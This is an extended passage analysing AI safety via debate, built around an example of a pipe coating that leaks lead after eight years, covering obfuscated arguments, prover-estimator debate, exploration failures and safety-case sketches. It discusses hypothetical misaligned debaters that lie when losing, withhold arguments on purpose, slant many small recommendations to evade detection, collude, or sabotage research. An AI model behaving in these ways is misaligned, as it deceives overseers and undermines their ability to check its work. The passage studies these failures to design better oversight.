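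The model of debate that Kovařík and Carey analyse can be used to work out which facts opposed debaters would raise. In the model, a world is a long list of features, and the judge can check any one of them. The answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of the features, such as the probability that Coating A will harm somebody. Both debaters know every feature. Each announces a number, and they then take turns revealing one feature at a time. The judge starts with accurate background probabilities and updates their belief as the debaters reveal features. The model leaves out lies, because the opponent could expose them and the judge could penalise them.

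Alice's payoff is the distance between the judge's final belief and Bob's number, minus the distance between that belief and her own number. If she says 0.2, Bob says 0.9 and the judge ends at 0.7, she receives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and he receives 0.3.

If the question is which coating is better, the answer doesn't depend on the dropped test, and revealing it never changes the judge's belief. A debater would mention the test only after running out of useful facts, and even then would have no reason to choose it over any other irrelevant fact. One of the debaters will want to reveal it if the question is instead how likely Coating A is to make people ill, because the test then affects the answer.

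Some facts matter only in combination. Suppose the town's water is equally likely to be acidic or alkaline, and the binder in Coating A is equally likely to be a kind that dissolves in acidic water or a kind that dissolves in alkaline water. If the manager learns only the type of water or only the type of binder, the chance that the binder will dissolve is still 50%. The manager needs both facts to know whether it will dissolve.

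Suppose each debater can reveal only one feature. Bob's one feature isn't enough to prove that the binder will dissolve, and Alice can always use hers to reveal something irrelevant. The judge's belief stays at 50%, so each debater does best by announcing 50%, even though both know that the binder will dissolve. If each could reveal two features, either debater could reveal both of the features needed for the proof, and the correct answer would win. The problem would be harder if each debater knew only one of those features, because strongly opposed debaters may fail to combine what they know.

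A real debater could put both facts into one sentence, so the problem is serious only for harms that depend on many facts. Kovařík and Carey consider it especially promising to let debaters make high-level claims, such as "this binder will dissolve in the town's water". That claim would commit Bob to a position, and Alice would have to say which part of it she disputes. Their results don't cover debates of this kind.

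Debates do better when each fact counts separately, like the pros and cons of a car. Each debater then reveals its strongest facts first, and the judge's error depends on the facts each side leaves unstated. Those facts can heavily favour one side. Suppose Alice has one fact that multiplies the odds in favour of Coating A by eight and another that doubles them, while Bob has ten facts about small harms that each halve them. If the odds start even and each debater makes two statements, the judge ends at four to one in favour of A, although all twelve facts together would make the odds 64 to one against it. Bob would gain by raising all ten of his facts, but he can state only two.

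Kovařík and Carey suggest checking a debate by reversing the speaking order. If this changes the debaters' rewards substantially, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The check would miss both of the problems above, because neither debater mentions the dropped test in either order, and in the binder example both debaters announce 0.5 whoever speaks first.

### What a losing debater does

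A Go player who is behind often starts a large fight. This worsens the expected score but improves the chance of winning, and only winning counts. Irving and colleagues expect the same of a losing debater, who may search for subtle arguments that might prove decisive. If they are right, debaters would sometimes look well beyond the obvious points. A losing debater also has a reason to mislead or lie, because that too makes the outcome less predictable.

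Suppose scores run from −1 to 1 and anything above zero is a win. A safe closing statement would leave Bob at −0.2. He could instead pursue a half-formed suspicion about how the binder ages. There is a 25% chance that it holds up and he scores 0.3; otherwise he scores −0.5. If only winning counts, he should pursue it, because the safe statement always loses.

Irving and colleagues suggest that graded scores could discourage such gambles, if the judge can provide them. The suspicion would then earn Bob −0.3 on average, compared with −0.2 for the safe statement, so he would keep it to himself. An invented corrosion study with the same odds would earn the same average, so graded scores discourage unlikely but honest claims as much as bluffs. Irving and colleagues also want judges to punish misleading statements that the opponent has exposed, even if the debate then fails to answer the original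 question. This targets deceit more directly, but the manager still has to tell an honest suspicion that turned out wrong from one that Bob made up.

A debater can also waste the opponent's time without saying anything false. Kovařík and Carey describe questions that allow one side to reveal an unlikely problem, which the other side must answer with an equally unlikely solution. Alice might reveal that the factory making Coating B failed a safety inspection, and Bob would have to use a statement to explain that it passed a second one. The manager's belief would be back where it started, but Bob would have one fewer statement in which to bring up the lead. In worse cases, he would need several statements to answer one of hers.

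A losing debater might raise a common harm if the judge can call off the debate. Kovařík and Carey mention a judge who can ignore uninformative debates as a possible extension of their model. Suppose both debaters receive zero when the judge does this. Bob expects −0.2, so he would want the manager to call off the debate, and the dropped test gives him a good argument for buying neither coating yet. If developers instead gave both debaters −0.5 for an inconclusive debate, even Bob would rather lose normally, and both would have a reason not to mention the test.

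## Harms that are too costly to find

Competition can reveal a harm like the lead only if a willing debater can find it with reasonable effort. Bob may stand to win the debate by naming the harm, and the manager may be ready to believe him, but the search would still take just as long.

### Checking a flaw and finding one

Suppose Alice defends Coating A with an argument of 1,000 steps. One step is wrong, all of them look equally plausible, and Bob has time to examine 20, so he has a 2% chance of finding the error. Even if he could examine 200, he would still miss it 80% of the time. If he does find it, though, the manager has to check only that step.

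Developers run many debates in training, so a 2% risk of exposure gives Alice a weak reason to be careful. If a careless argument would otherwise win three percentage points more often than a careful one, training still favours the careless argument.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge needs to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation. Bob points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs, and the judge looks up only that step. For a calculation of about a million steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits: 20 to learn which step Bob means, one for Alice's result and two for the inputs. But like the 2018 theorem, this result assumes "all-powerful" debaters, so it doesn't count the computation Bob needs to find the faulty step. A real debater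 might have to check about a million steps to find it.

Checking can also take a lot of work. Kenton and colleagues note that deriving an answer independently is much harder for a judge than recognising a single faulty step.

In the coating case, Bob has to connect two papers. If 1,000 papers might be relevant, there are 499,500 pairs, and if Bob can consider 10,000 of them at random, he has a 2% chance of finding the right one. If the harm depended on three papers, there would be about 166 million combinations, and his chance would fall to 0.006%. The manager's work would hardly change, since reading three papers takes little longer than reading two.

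Random search is a pessimistic assumption, however. A chemist would start with papers on how binders age and papers on what pigments contain. If there are 60 papers on binders and 50 on pigments, Bob has only 3,000 pairs to consider and can check them all. Whether the search takes a reasonable amount of work therefore depends mostly on how well a debater can guess where to look.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

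An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that both debaters know is there but neither can locate. Such arguments are easy to build. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* credits Barnes and Christiano with naming the problem in 2020. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim that Coating A will never release lead. She picks a statement that neither debater can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, such as "the water in these pipes stays below 15 degrees all year". She then claims that the water stays below 15 degrees, and that if it does, the coating releases no lead. Exactly one of these claims is wrong, the first if the water gets warmer and the second if it stays below 15 degrees. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but has only an even chance of picking the faulty claim.

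Alice can split each claim again in much the same way, with a small refinement to avoid creating more false claims, and she doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, one of which is false, and Bob is like the debater who can examine 20 steps out of 1,000.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner example. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. She divides the smaller numbers into intervals and says that none of the intervals contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, so he is certain that at least one interval does contain a factor. But to say which, he would have to factor the number. Nobody knows a fast way to do that, and a widely used encryption system relies on this difficulty.

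Debate usually requires a debater to be specific. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. Committing to that lemma as the first mistake stops the debater from switching to a new objection whenever an old one fails. Bob can't make such a commitment if he knows only that there is a mistake somewhere.

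The judge can't simply accept Bob's claim that there must be an error somewhere, because Alice could use the same claim to defeat any long, correct argument of his. But a judge who always dismisses the claim will accept obfuscated arguments. With prime numbers, the judge might at least notice that Bob's test is much simpler than Alice's claims about every interval. Obfuscated arguments also arose in debates between people about physics problems, where they were harder to tell from honest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that debaters may drift towards such arguments in some settings.

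The lead is a different problem because perhaps neither debater suspects that anything is wrong. If Bob knows that Alice's argument is flawed, he can search longer or at least tell the manager that he doubts it, but he has no reason to do either if he doesn't suspect a flaw. Alice's statements may all be true. She might say that the coating passed a five-year test and that similar coatings are in use elsewhere, and leave the manager to conclude that the coating is safe.

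### Simulating eight years of wear

Debate can search for some delayed harms that nobody suspects beforehand. Suppose both debaters accept a computer model of the coating in which each day's condition follows from the condition on the day before. If Alice says that the water contains no lead after eight years (2,922 days) and Bob disagrees, they can keep halving the disputed period, as in the dispute about counting primes. Alice states the coating's condition at each midpoint, and after 12 divisions they disagree about a single day. The manager, with some help from an engineer, then checks whether that day's wear follows from the day before.

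Bob has to run the model himself to know which half is wrong, but this takes him no more work than it takes Alice. When he runs it, he sees lead in the eighth year, a harm that neither debater was looking for. This is probably the best case for debate on delayed harms. But if the model leaves out how the binder ages, both debaters get the same reassuring result and have nothing to dispute.

Irving and colleagues point out that the method also fails when each step involves chance. Suppose acidic water weakens the binder, and each month has a 10% chance of an acidic spell. About ten spells are likely over 96 months, but Alice presents a history with none, which has a probability of about one in 25,000. Whichever month Bob narrows the dispute to, the manager will see no acidic spell and will side with Alice, because any single month has a 90% chance of having none.

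Bob could reply that her history should contain about ten spells. Irving and colleagues suggest replies of this kind, in which a debater points to a quantity that develops implausibly, but they doubt that such a quantity always exists. Bob could also present a second believable history in which the coating fails. This would show that one history can't settle the question, but a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a typical history. Finally, developers could fix all the random numbers in advance, which would make the simulation deterministic again. Irving and colleagues think that real debaters probably couldn't learn to play that game, especially in a chaotic system, and they left the problem open.

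*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* offers a partial solution. For each step, Alice states a probability instead of an outcome, such as a 10% chance of an acidic spell in March. Separate copies of the two debaters each supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the numbers and drops any whole part. If the numbers are 0.70 and 0.35, the result is 0.05, which is below 0.10, so the spell occurs. Neither side can steer the result as long as the other side's number is random. If Bob thinks 10% is wrong, he can stop the debate, and the judge estimates the probability by collecting many human judgments on that one step.

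The protocol has trouble with tiny errors that add up. Suppose there is a one in 2,922 chance each day of a pressure surge that cracks the coating. The chance of at least one surge in eight years is then about 63%. If Alice halves the daily figure, she is wrong about each day by less than 0.02 percentage points, but her estimate for the eight years falls to about 39%, an error about 1,400 times as large.

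The guarantee requires a limit K on how much errors can grow in this way, and the number of human judgments rises with K squared. The protocol stops saving work roughly when K reaches the square root of the number of steps, which here is only 54. Many delayed harms come from rare events over long periods, so they are likely to fall where the method is weakest. Alice also has to write out the whole argument step by step, which recursive debate was supposed to avoid.

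### Stating a probability instead of a location

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, lets Bob express doubt without saying where the flaw is. It works as follows.

1. Alice, the prover, says whether the main claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
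3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks up that subclaim in turn.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last small claim directly.

In each round, Alice bets on whether the probability Bob gave a claim earlier is too high or too low compared with the probability his new estimates imply for it. In the last round, the human judgment replaces his new estimates. She wins only if she gets the direction right, and Bob loses whatever she wins. Suppose Bob gives the last claim a probability of 0.3 and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.7 if the human finds the claim true and loses 0.3 if not. If such claims are true 30% of the time, her average gain is zero.

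Suppose Alice obfuscates by offering ten subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If Alice says that one of these probabilities is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so again she gains nothing on average. In the older form of debate, Bob would have had to pick the false subclaim, with a one in ten chance of being right.

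The guarantee has two parts. First, if Alice is honest, can answer all her own subclaims, and makes an argument that is stable in a sense explained below, she earns at least a certain average reward whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs not too much more computation than she does and who limits her average reward to about that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. So if training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob adapts to it, she answers nearly all questions correctly. To reach that equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

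The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a single debate can still go wrong. Li and colleagues say their own protocol gives a stronger guarantee, which covers the worst case.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a modest-sized Bob exists, but they don't give a practical way to find him. Their proof constructs his estimates by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers. They acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure, because obtaining the true answers would take exponential computing power. Experiments would have to show whether ordinary training would produce him.

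### Why claims of safety are a hard case

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if small doubts about its subclaims create only limited doubt about its conclusion. Specifically, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A July 2026 revision of their paper corrected this definition after three new co-authors found an error in the main theorem.

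If Alice has two true subclaims and either is enough to support her conclusion, the conclusion fails only if both do, so ρ is 1. If she needs both, the conclusion fails if either does, so ρ is 2. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate breaks up a claim. When ρ is 1, that reward stays at 1 however long the debate goes on.

The earlier claim that Coating A causes no serious harm has a hundred supporting statements, and Alice can reach single statements by dividing them in half seven times. She needs both halves every time, so ρ is 2 and her guaranteed reward is 1/2⁸, or 1/256. She could use fewer rounds with more subclaims in each, but every subclaim she adds would multiply the computation Bob needs by at least eight.

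In general, the training signal is on the order of 1/ρ^d, compared with 1/q^d if Bob picks one of q subclaims at random each time. The protocol does much better than random picking when ρ is much smaller than q. When every subclaim is essential, as in a list of excluded harms, ρ equals q and the protocol does no better.

The protocol is at least cautious in such cases. Stability matters only for rewarding honest arguments, so the right kind of Bob can still defeat a false claim of safety if the argument for it is unstable. But a safe coating may lose for the same reason, and Alice would then need to find an argument with more redundancy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review, where a reviewer who can't find a bug can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Similarly, if Bob half suspects that the coating becomes harmful as it ages, he might give Alice's claim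 of safety a low probability until she supplies an accelerated ageing test.

It is less clear that the protocol helps with a harm that none of Alice's subclaims cover. The theorem assumes that the rule for getting from the subclaims to the main claim is correct. If no subclaim covers the binder, and the rule is that a coating is safe when all the subclaims are true, Bob can estimate every subclaim perfectly and the conclusion will still be wrong.

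Developers could add a subclaim such as "there are no other serious harms". Bob might know that one in ten such lists has turned out to be incomplete and give the subclaim a probability of 0.9. This would help, because he could warn the manager without having found the lead. But if Alice pursues the subclaim to the end, a human has to judge it, and a manager who has never thought of the lead will probably say that the list is complete. Bob then loses 0.1 for a sensible estimate. After enough such losses, he will learn to predict what managers believe about lists instead of how often lists are incomplete. Developers could avoid this by training on old cases whose long-term results are known, but only for technologies that have a long record.

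### Harms made of many harmless choices

Some harms can build up without any single false statement causing them. Suppose the utility asks an AI for a hundred minor recommendations a year, on things like gaskets, pump pressure and flushing schedules. Each recommendation is sensible but adds 0.1 units of lead to the water, where the safe limit is 10. In a debate about one gasket, Bob can truthfully say that it adds 0.1 units, and the manager will rightly consider this unimportant. After a hundred such debates, the water has reached the limit even though every verdict was correct.

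Bob could win if the question were whether to adopt the whole year's recommendations together. But someone would have to think to ask that question, and adding up many small effects is another search that takes a lot of work.

A debater with its own aim could exploit this. When many small slants add up, as in the model that Holland and colleagues analyse, the information conveyed per round is proportional to the square of the slant. A debater that halves the slant therefore needs about four times as many rounds to convey the same amount, but is less likely to lose a round because of it.

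Their partial remedy is to check consistency over a moving window of rounds, because random errors tend to cancel out in an average while a persistent slant remains. If each round had a yes-or-no outcome with even odds, a slant of one percentage point would be invisible over 100 rounds, where chance typically moves the average by five points. Over 10,000 rounds, chance typically moves it by only half a point, and the slant begins to show. The check makes more work for the judge and requires a trusted standard to compare the statements with. Similarly, the utility could measure lead from time to time, but only if somebody had already thought to look for it.

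In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to identify the harm. They consider tasks with many acceptable answers, where a misaligned AI can choose whichever suits its own aims. In their main example, an AI gives sound advice on which experiments to run but systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked.

The proposed remedy is another zero-sum game. Before Alice answers, Bob secretly writes a test that labels some answers "evil". Alice wins if her answer isn't labelled evil. If it is, Bob wins, provided he can produce an answer that scores about as well and isn't labelled evil. Suppose Bob's test labels any answer that recommends a gasket containing brass. He doesn't need to know that brass has anything to do with lead. Alice doesn't know what the test is, and the next one may be about rubber or a supplier. Her best defence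 is to vary her recommendations among all the gaskets that score equally well, which stops her from consistently choosing the ones that release lead.

Pfau and Irving begin with the modest goal that no more than half of Alice's answers be bad. To reach it, they assume that every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar score, as would be true if the bad answers were good ones with a small flaw added. This assumption fails if all the gaskets that score well release lead, and varying the gaskets then achieves nothing.

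The value of the modest goal depends on the kind of harm. If a hundred choices each add 0.1 units of lead, making half of them harmless reduces the total from 10 units to five. If a disaster requires 20 particular choices to coincide, and each now has an independent one-in-two chance of occurring, the probability of all 20 is about one in a million. The game would therefore help much more against plots that need coordination than against harms that accumulate.

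The argument also assumes that the players reach equilibrium, which in its basic form requires unlimited computing power. Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to tests that a short prompt can describe, so that he doesn't waste effort on differences such as variable names in a program. This works only if short prompts can describe the features that matter for safety. They also warn that Alice and Bob might collude if they share a misaligned goal.

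Commenters on the proposal raised two objections. The first was that Bob could write a test that labels harmless answers "evil" and so push a well-behaved Alice into giving harmful ones. The reply was that harmful answers are probably rare among those that score well, so an Alice who varies her answers would still mostly give good ones. The second was that ordinary comparison can already deal with the missing research advice, because a judge should prefer advice that mentions the overlooked problem to advice that doesn't, as long as the judge can recognise the problem once somebody points it out. This is true, but somebody still has to find the problem, and the proposal is meant partly for cases where that is too hard.

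Pfau and Irving report no experiments and say it isn't clear to them how well the game works with limited computation and data. One test suggested in the discussion of their post is to train a model to write code with security holes, then train it on the game and see whether the rate of holes returns to normal.

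## Arguments that training never leads debaters to try

A debater may also fail to make a search that takes little effort. Suppose Bob's model was trained on both the binder paper and the pigment paper, and could connect them in a few seconds. Bob still has to start thinking about how coatings age, and whether he does depends on what was rewarded in earlier debates.

### Reward strengthens only what a debater tries

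Developers train debaters by reinforcement learning. The model produces an attempt, partly at random, and receives a reward. The training algorithm then makes attempts that did better than average more likely. If Bob never makes a certain kind of argument, it never earns a reward, so the algorithm cannot reinforce it. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), a paper on training robots, describes this as a general bottleneck, because a model can improve on its current behaviour only by producing attempts unlike those it already favours.

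Suppose Bob makes the right kind of argument about ageing once in 100,000 debates. The chance that he makes it at least once in n debates is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

If Bob makes an argument once per 100,000 debates on average, the chance that it appears at least once in training is about 10% with 10,000 debates and 63% with 100,000. Developers would need about 300,000 debates to raise that chance to 95%. Even if winning once with the argument doubled Bob's chance of making it in each later debate, he would need another 50,000 debates on average to make it again.

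A rate this low is plausible. To warn the manager about the lead, Bob has to think about the long term, pick out the binder, recall how it ages, recall what the pigment contains, and explain all this so the manager can follow. If he takes each of these five steps one time in ten, he completes the argument once in 100,000 debates. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds the same difficulty in reasoning tasks, where the chance of producing a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so completing four of the five steps usually earns no reward.

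The survey also covers curriculum learning, in which developers start with easier problems. If they gave Bob the first two steps of the argument, he would complete it about ten times in 10,000 debates. *Prompt Driven Exploration* uses hints in a similar way. A second model examines where a robot fails and rewrites its instructions. In one case, adding the word "completely" was enough for the robot to succeed. The method works even on tasks that the robot could never do at first. But anyone watching can see that a robot has failed, whereas a debate in which nobody mentions the lead looks normal. Developers could give a general hint, such as "consider what happens after several years," but they wouldn't know that Bob needs one about binders.

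The calculation probably underestimates Bob's chance of finding the objection, because a language model already knows a lot about how materials age. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) suggests that such prior knowledge may be key to efficient exploration, although it is unclear which older exploration techniques, if any, work for modern language models. Bob can also consider many objections in private before choosing one. If he considered 20 per debate, each with a one in 100,000 chance of being the right one, his chance of thinking of it at least once in 10,000 debates would rise from 10% to 86%. He would still have to prefer it to objections that usually win. Winning with one argument may also lead him to try similar ones, so if he wins by predicting rust in the second year, he may go on to ask about the eighth.

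### Training can narrow the range of attempts

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested whether reinforcement learning lets language models solve problems they couldn't solve before. They compared models' answers to mathematics, coding, logic and factual questions before and after training, and let each model try each question hundreds or thousands of times.

Training made the models much more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, one model's success rate on the first attempt rose from 12% to 96%. But with 2,048 attempts per question, the untrained model also solved every problem, so training had mainly made it quicker to reach solutions it could already find. On a task about counting legs, the trained model solved 28% of the questions on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the untrained one. With 1,024 attempts per question, the untrained model solved 40%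 and the trained one 30%.

Across about 3,400 questions, one trained model solved 48 that the original never solved, and failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once. The 48 show that reinforcement learning can add something new, but every model that Wu and colleagues tested lost more solvable questions than it gained.

Some trained models also became less predictable in their wording while their final answers became more alike. If the same happened in debate, developers might see Bob phrase his critiques in many ways and overlook that he always raises the same few objections.

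How much the range narrows seems to depend on the training method. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds mathematically that the basic method, policy gradient, suffers from "diversity collapse", and that Q-learning, an alternative, reduces the problem. Wu and colleagues also trained one model on example solutions and another by reinforcement learning, from the same starting model and on the same problems. On a set of science problems, reinforcement learning did better with one attempt (41% against 36%), but learning from examples did better with 256 attempts (67% against 55%). This is some reason to show debaters human arguments about delayed harms before rewarding them for winning. Irving and colleagues mention training on human statements as a possible variant of debate.

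None of these experiments involved debate. The models were small by current standards, worked alone, and answered questions with checkable answers. A debater faces an opponent that changes during training, which may push it towards new arguments.

### How both debaters come to ignore the long term

Training can discourage arguments about delayed harms even if Bob sometimes makes them. Suppose he wins 40% of debates with his ordinary objections, but only 25% with a vague warning that coatings can age badly, because Alice easily dismisses it. He would win 80% with a detailed warning that included the binder, the pigment and the eight years.

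Early in training, Bob gives 100 warnings about the long term, 99 of them vague and one detailed. Together they win about 26% of the time, below his usual 40%. The algorithm strengthens the detailed warning but weakens the other 99. All 100 begin with the same thought about ageing, so if the algorithm mostly adjusts this shared first step, Bob will stop thinking about ageing altogether. These warnings would beat his usual win rate only if more than about 27% of them were detailed, and he won't reach that share without practice.

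Alice gains nothing from checking how her coating ages if Bob never asks about it. If checking uses up reasoning that she could spend on answering his usual objections, she will learn to skip it. Both debaters then argue well about cost, smell and installation, but neither considers how the coating will have aged by the eighth year.

Developers can't easily tell from the rewards that debaters never try some arguments, because two copies of a model competing on equal terms each win half the time on average, however good or bad they both are.

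Later events don't correct the habit either, because the debaters keep their rewards whatever inspectors find in the water eight years later. A Go program that neglects a certain kind of move is more likely to be corrected, because an opponent who exploits the gap wins under the actual rules of Go, whereas exploiting Bob's gap in the coating debate harms only the people who drink the water.

Irving and colleagues also expect human time to be too expensive for people to judge every debate, so they suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. If none of the verdicts it learned from concerned predictions about ageing binders, it may well misjudge the first one it sees, and Bob could be punished for finally making the argument.

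### Forgetting how to point out flaws

Debaters can also lose skills, as in the cycle where honest debaters forget how to expose lies. Irving and colleagues know of no theoretical reason why self-play should settle on the best play instead. The first version of AlphaGo trained against a pool of earlier versions of itself to avoid such cycles, but later versions did not need one.

Suppose one in 50 of Alice's early plans has a delayed harm, which gives Bob 200 chances to practise finding one in 10,000 debates. If she improves until only one plan in 5,000 has such a harm, he gets two chances in the same number of debates. Meanwhile, training keeps adjusting him for other kinds of argument, and his skill at finding delayed harms may fade.

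With ordinary lies, the cycle partly corrects itself. When lying starts to win debates, lies become common, and Bob has a reason to learn to expose them again. The same correction happens with delayed harms only if Bob still mentions one now and then. If he has almost stopped, Alice can go back to proposing cheap coatings that break down after eight years, and she won't lose any debates for it. Having Bob debate a pool of earlier Alices would give him harmful plans to practise on, but he would still have to recognise the harm in them.

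Real debaters will never play perfectly, so Irving and colleagues also consider debaters who play almost perfectly. They hope that such debaters, though they would sometimes miss arguments, wouldn't deliberately mislead the judge, but they admit that this is "far from a solid argument". For the lead, a missed argument is as damaging as a lie. A Bob who misses one winning argument in a hundred may have close to the best possible win rate, but the arguments he misses could all be about delayed harms.

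### What a safety case would need to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The AI works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours, does work that would take a human one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The sketch rests on four claims.

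1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit during deployment.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The first claim depends on exploration. At a local equilibrium, neither debater can gain from a small change in its behaviour. At a global equilibrium, neither can gain from a change of any size, or can gain only a little if the equilibrium is approximate. The Bob who has given up on long-term warnings is at a local equilibrium. He would win more often if he switched to detailed warnings whenever a coating ages badly, but giving a few more vague warnings would only make him lose more debates.

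Buhl and colleagues would show that training has reached a local equilibrium by checking that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. A pair of debaters who ignore the eighth year could pass both checks. Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that training won't get stuck in a local equilibrium that isn't a global one. Researchers can efficiently compute the equilibrium of simpler games that are small enough to write out as a table, but debate isn't such a game. Buhl and colleagues also suspect that some knowledge is hard to turn into step-by-step arguments. Bob might have learned from many examples to distrust a certain binder and still be unable to say why.

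A model might also withhold arguments on purpose. Buhl and colleagues consider this the main threat to their first claim, though they call that judgment "mostly a hunch".

They therefore want exploration guarantees, or evidence that the debaters aren't missing out on much reward from strategies they haven't tried. Such evidence would be useful whatever the reason a strategy went untried, so it could also reveal whether Bob has never thought about ageing.

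Their sketch lists six candidate methods. One is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her win rate falls from 60% to 45%, Bob had been missing good arguments. If it barely moves, he probably hadn't missed many. Another is to take many attempts from a trusted model and keep the best. If a typical critique wins 40% of the time and the best of 1,000 wins 70%, further training should be able to gain some of that extra reward.

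Both methods are better at revealing common omissions than rare ones. If Bob has a one in 100,000 chance of making the argument about lead in each debate, he has only about a 10% chance of making it at least once in 10,000 extra debates. If the trusted model is equally unlikely to produce the argument in each attempt, it has only about a 1% chance of producing it in 1,000 attempts.

Developers could also train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, or experiment on models that have a known exploration problem to see which techniques fix it. The remaining two candidates involve examining the inside of the network. Developers could look for a formal explanation of why training settled where it did, or study the structure of its weights for signs that some extra training data would have an unusually large effect on reward.

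Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that new techniques for looking inside models will be necessary. They are optimistic about this research but say nobody yet knows how to get robust exploration guarantees, and they call this "a major gap" in the sketch.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also posted the sketch on a forum, where one commenter argued that ordinary difficulties with exploration might make the approach fail. The tree of possible arguments is exponentially large, so debaters would have to explore extremely well to play well throughout it. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving for as long as training continued, so developers couldn't tell when the debaters were good enough. One of the sketch's authors told another commenter that the team didn't yet know whether any of its ideas for guarantees would work.

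The commenter's objection is strong against a guarantee that covers every possible argument. A water utility might settle for evidence that Bob finds most of the harms a good chemist would find. Developers could test this on coatings with known defects, though the test would provide little evidence about whether Bob finds unfamiliar kinds of harm.

Even with perfect exploration, a debater would learn to make only the arguments that earn reward. If the manager always ignores predictions about the eighth year, Bob will correctly learn not to make them once he has tried every argument. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration doesn't necessarily improve outcomes if the reward is bad.

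### Whether continued training catches the harm

In the sketch, debates and training continue after deployment. Debaters argue whether each answer is true or each action is the right next step, and developers regularly retrain the system on the verdicts. Buhl and colleagues limit this approach to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do little damage.

Let L be the most damage that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows at most in proportion to Lk√T. If a fraction e of decisions remains wrong even at equilibrium, the bound gains a term proportional to LeT.

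Suppose L is 1, k is 10 and e is 5%. Leaving out constant factors, the first term is 1,000 and the second is 500 after 10,000 decisions. After a million decisions, the first is 10,000 and the second is 50,000. So in the long run, most of the damage comes from errors that retraining doesn't correct.

The lead is an error of this kind. If the utility lines one street a week with Coating A and retrains the debaters every month, then after eight years it will have lined 416 streets and retrained the debaters 96 times, each time with verdicts that recorded Coating A as a success. Retraining every day wouldn't help, because nobody would learn about the lead until the eight years had passed.

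Buhl and colleagues expect random judging errors to average out over training, but worry about systematic ones. A manager who approves a coating whenever nobody mentions its slow-developing defects is making a systematic error. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge in their sketch that debates on questions such as whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss statements that are true but misleading, and errors that are harmless individually but harmful together.

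The fourth claim offers some protection that doesn't depend on the verdicts. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be. They then argue that sabotaging a paper would take more bad actions than the AI's error rate allows before the next reset. Limits on what a system can do still work when nobody notices the harm. However, the argument holds only if harm can't build up from one run to the next, and a utility can't reset its pipes. It could line the pipes on a single street and wait eight years, but it would then be relying on the trial instead of the debate.

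### Learning from verdicts without seeing the truth

Lechner and colleagues use a mathematical model in which a proposer suggests a yes-or-no answer and gives an argument, a responder argues against it, and a judge announces a verdict. The debaters know which kinds of judge are possible but not which one they have, and they never see the correct answer.

In one construction, the debaters face the same question repeatedly, and the proposer can choose between two arguments. After the good argument, the judge gives the correct answer whatever the responder says, but after the bad one, it gives the responder's answer. The proposer starts with a random answer and argument, and changes them only after losing.

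Suppose the responder always agrees with the proposer. If the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, which happens a quarter of the time, the judge confirms the wrong answer. The proposer has won, so it never tries anything else, and every later answer is wrong too. Over T rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4.

The usual objective, minimising losses in the worst case, allows a responder to agree with the proposer, absurd as that seems. In the worst case, the proposer has the right answer and the good argument, and the responder loses every round whatever it does. All its strategies, including agreeing, are therefore equally good by this standard. Lechner and colleagues recommend that the responder minimise regret instead, which here counts only the losses it could have avoided. A responder that always contradicts the proposer has no regret. The proposer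 then keeps losing until it finds the right answer and the good argument, after at most one and a half mistakes on average.

Ordinary training would probably escape this trap, because a responder who disagreed even once would win and learn to disagree again. The proposer's position is closer to the coating case. Alice keeps winning with a wrong answer, so she has no reason to look for a better one.

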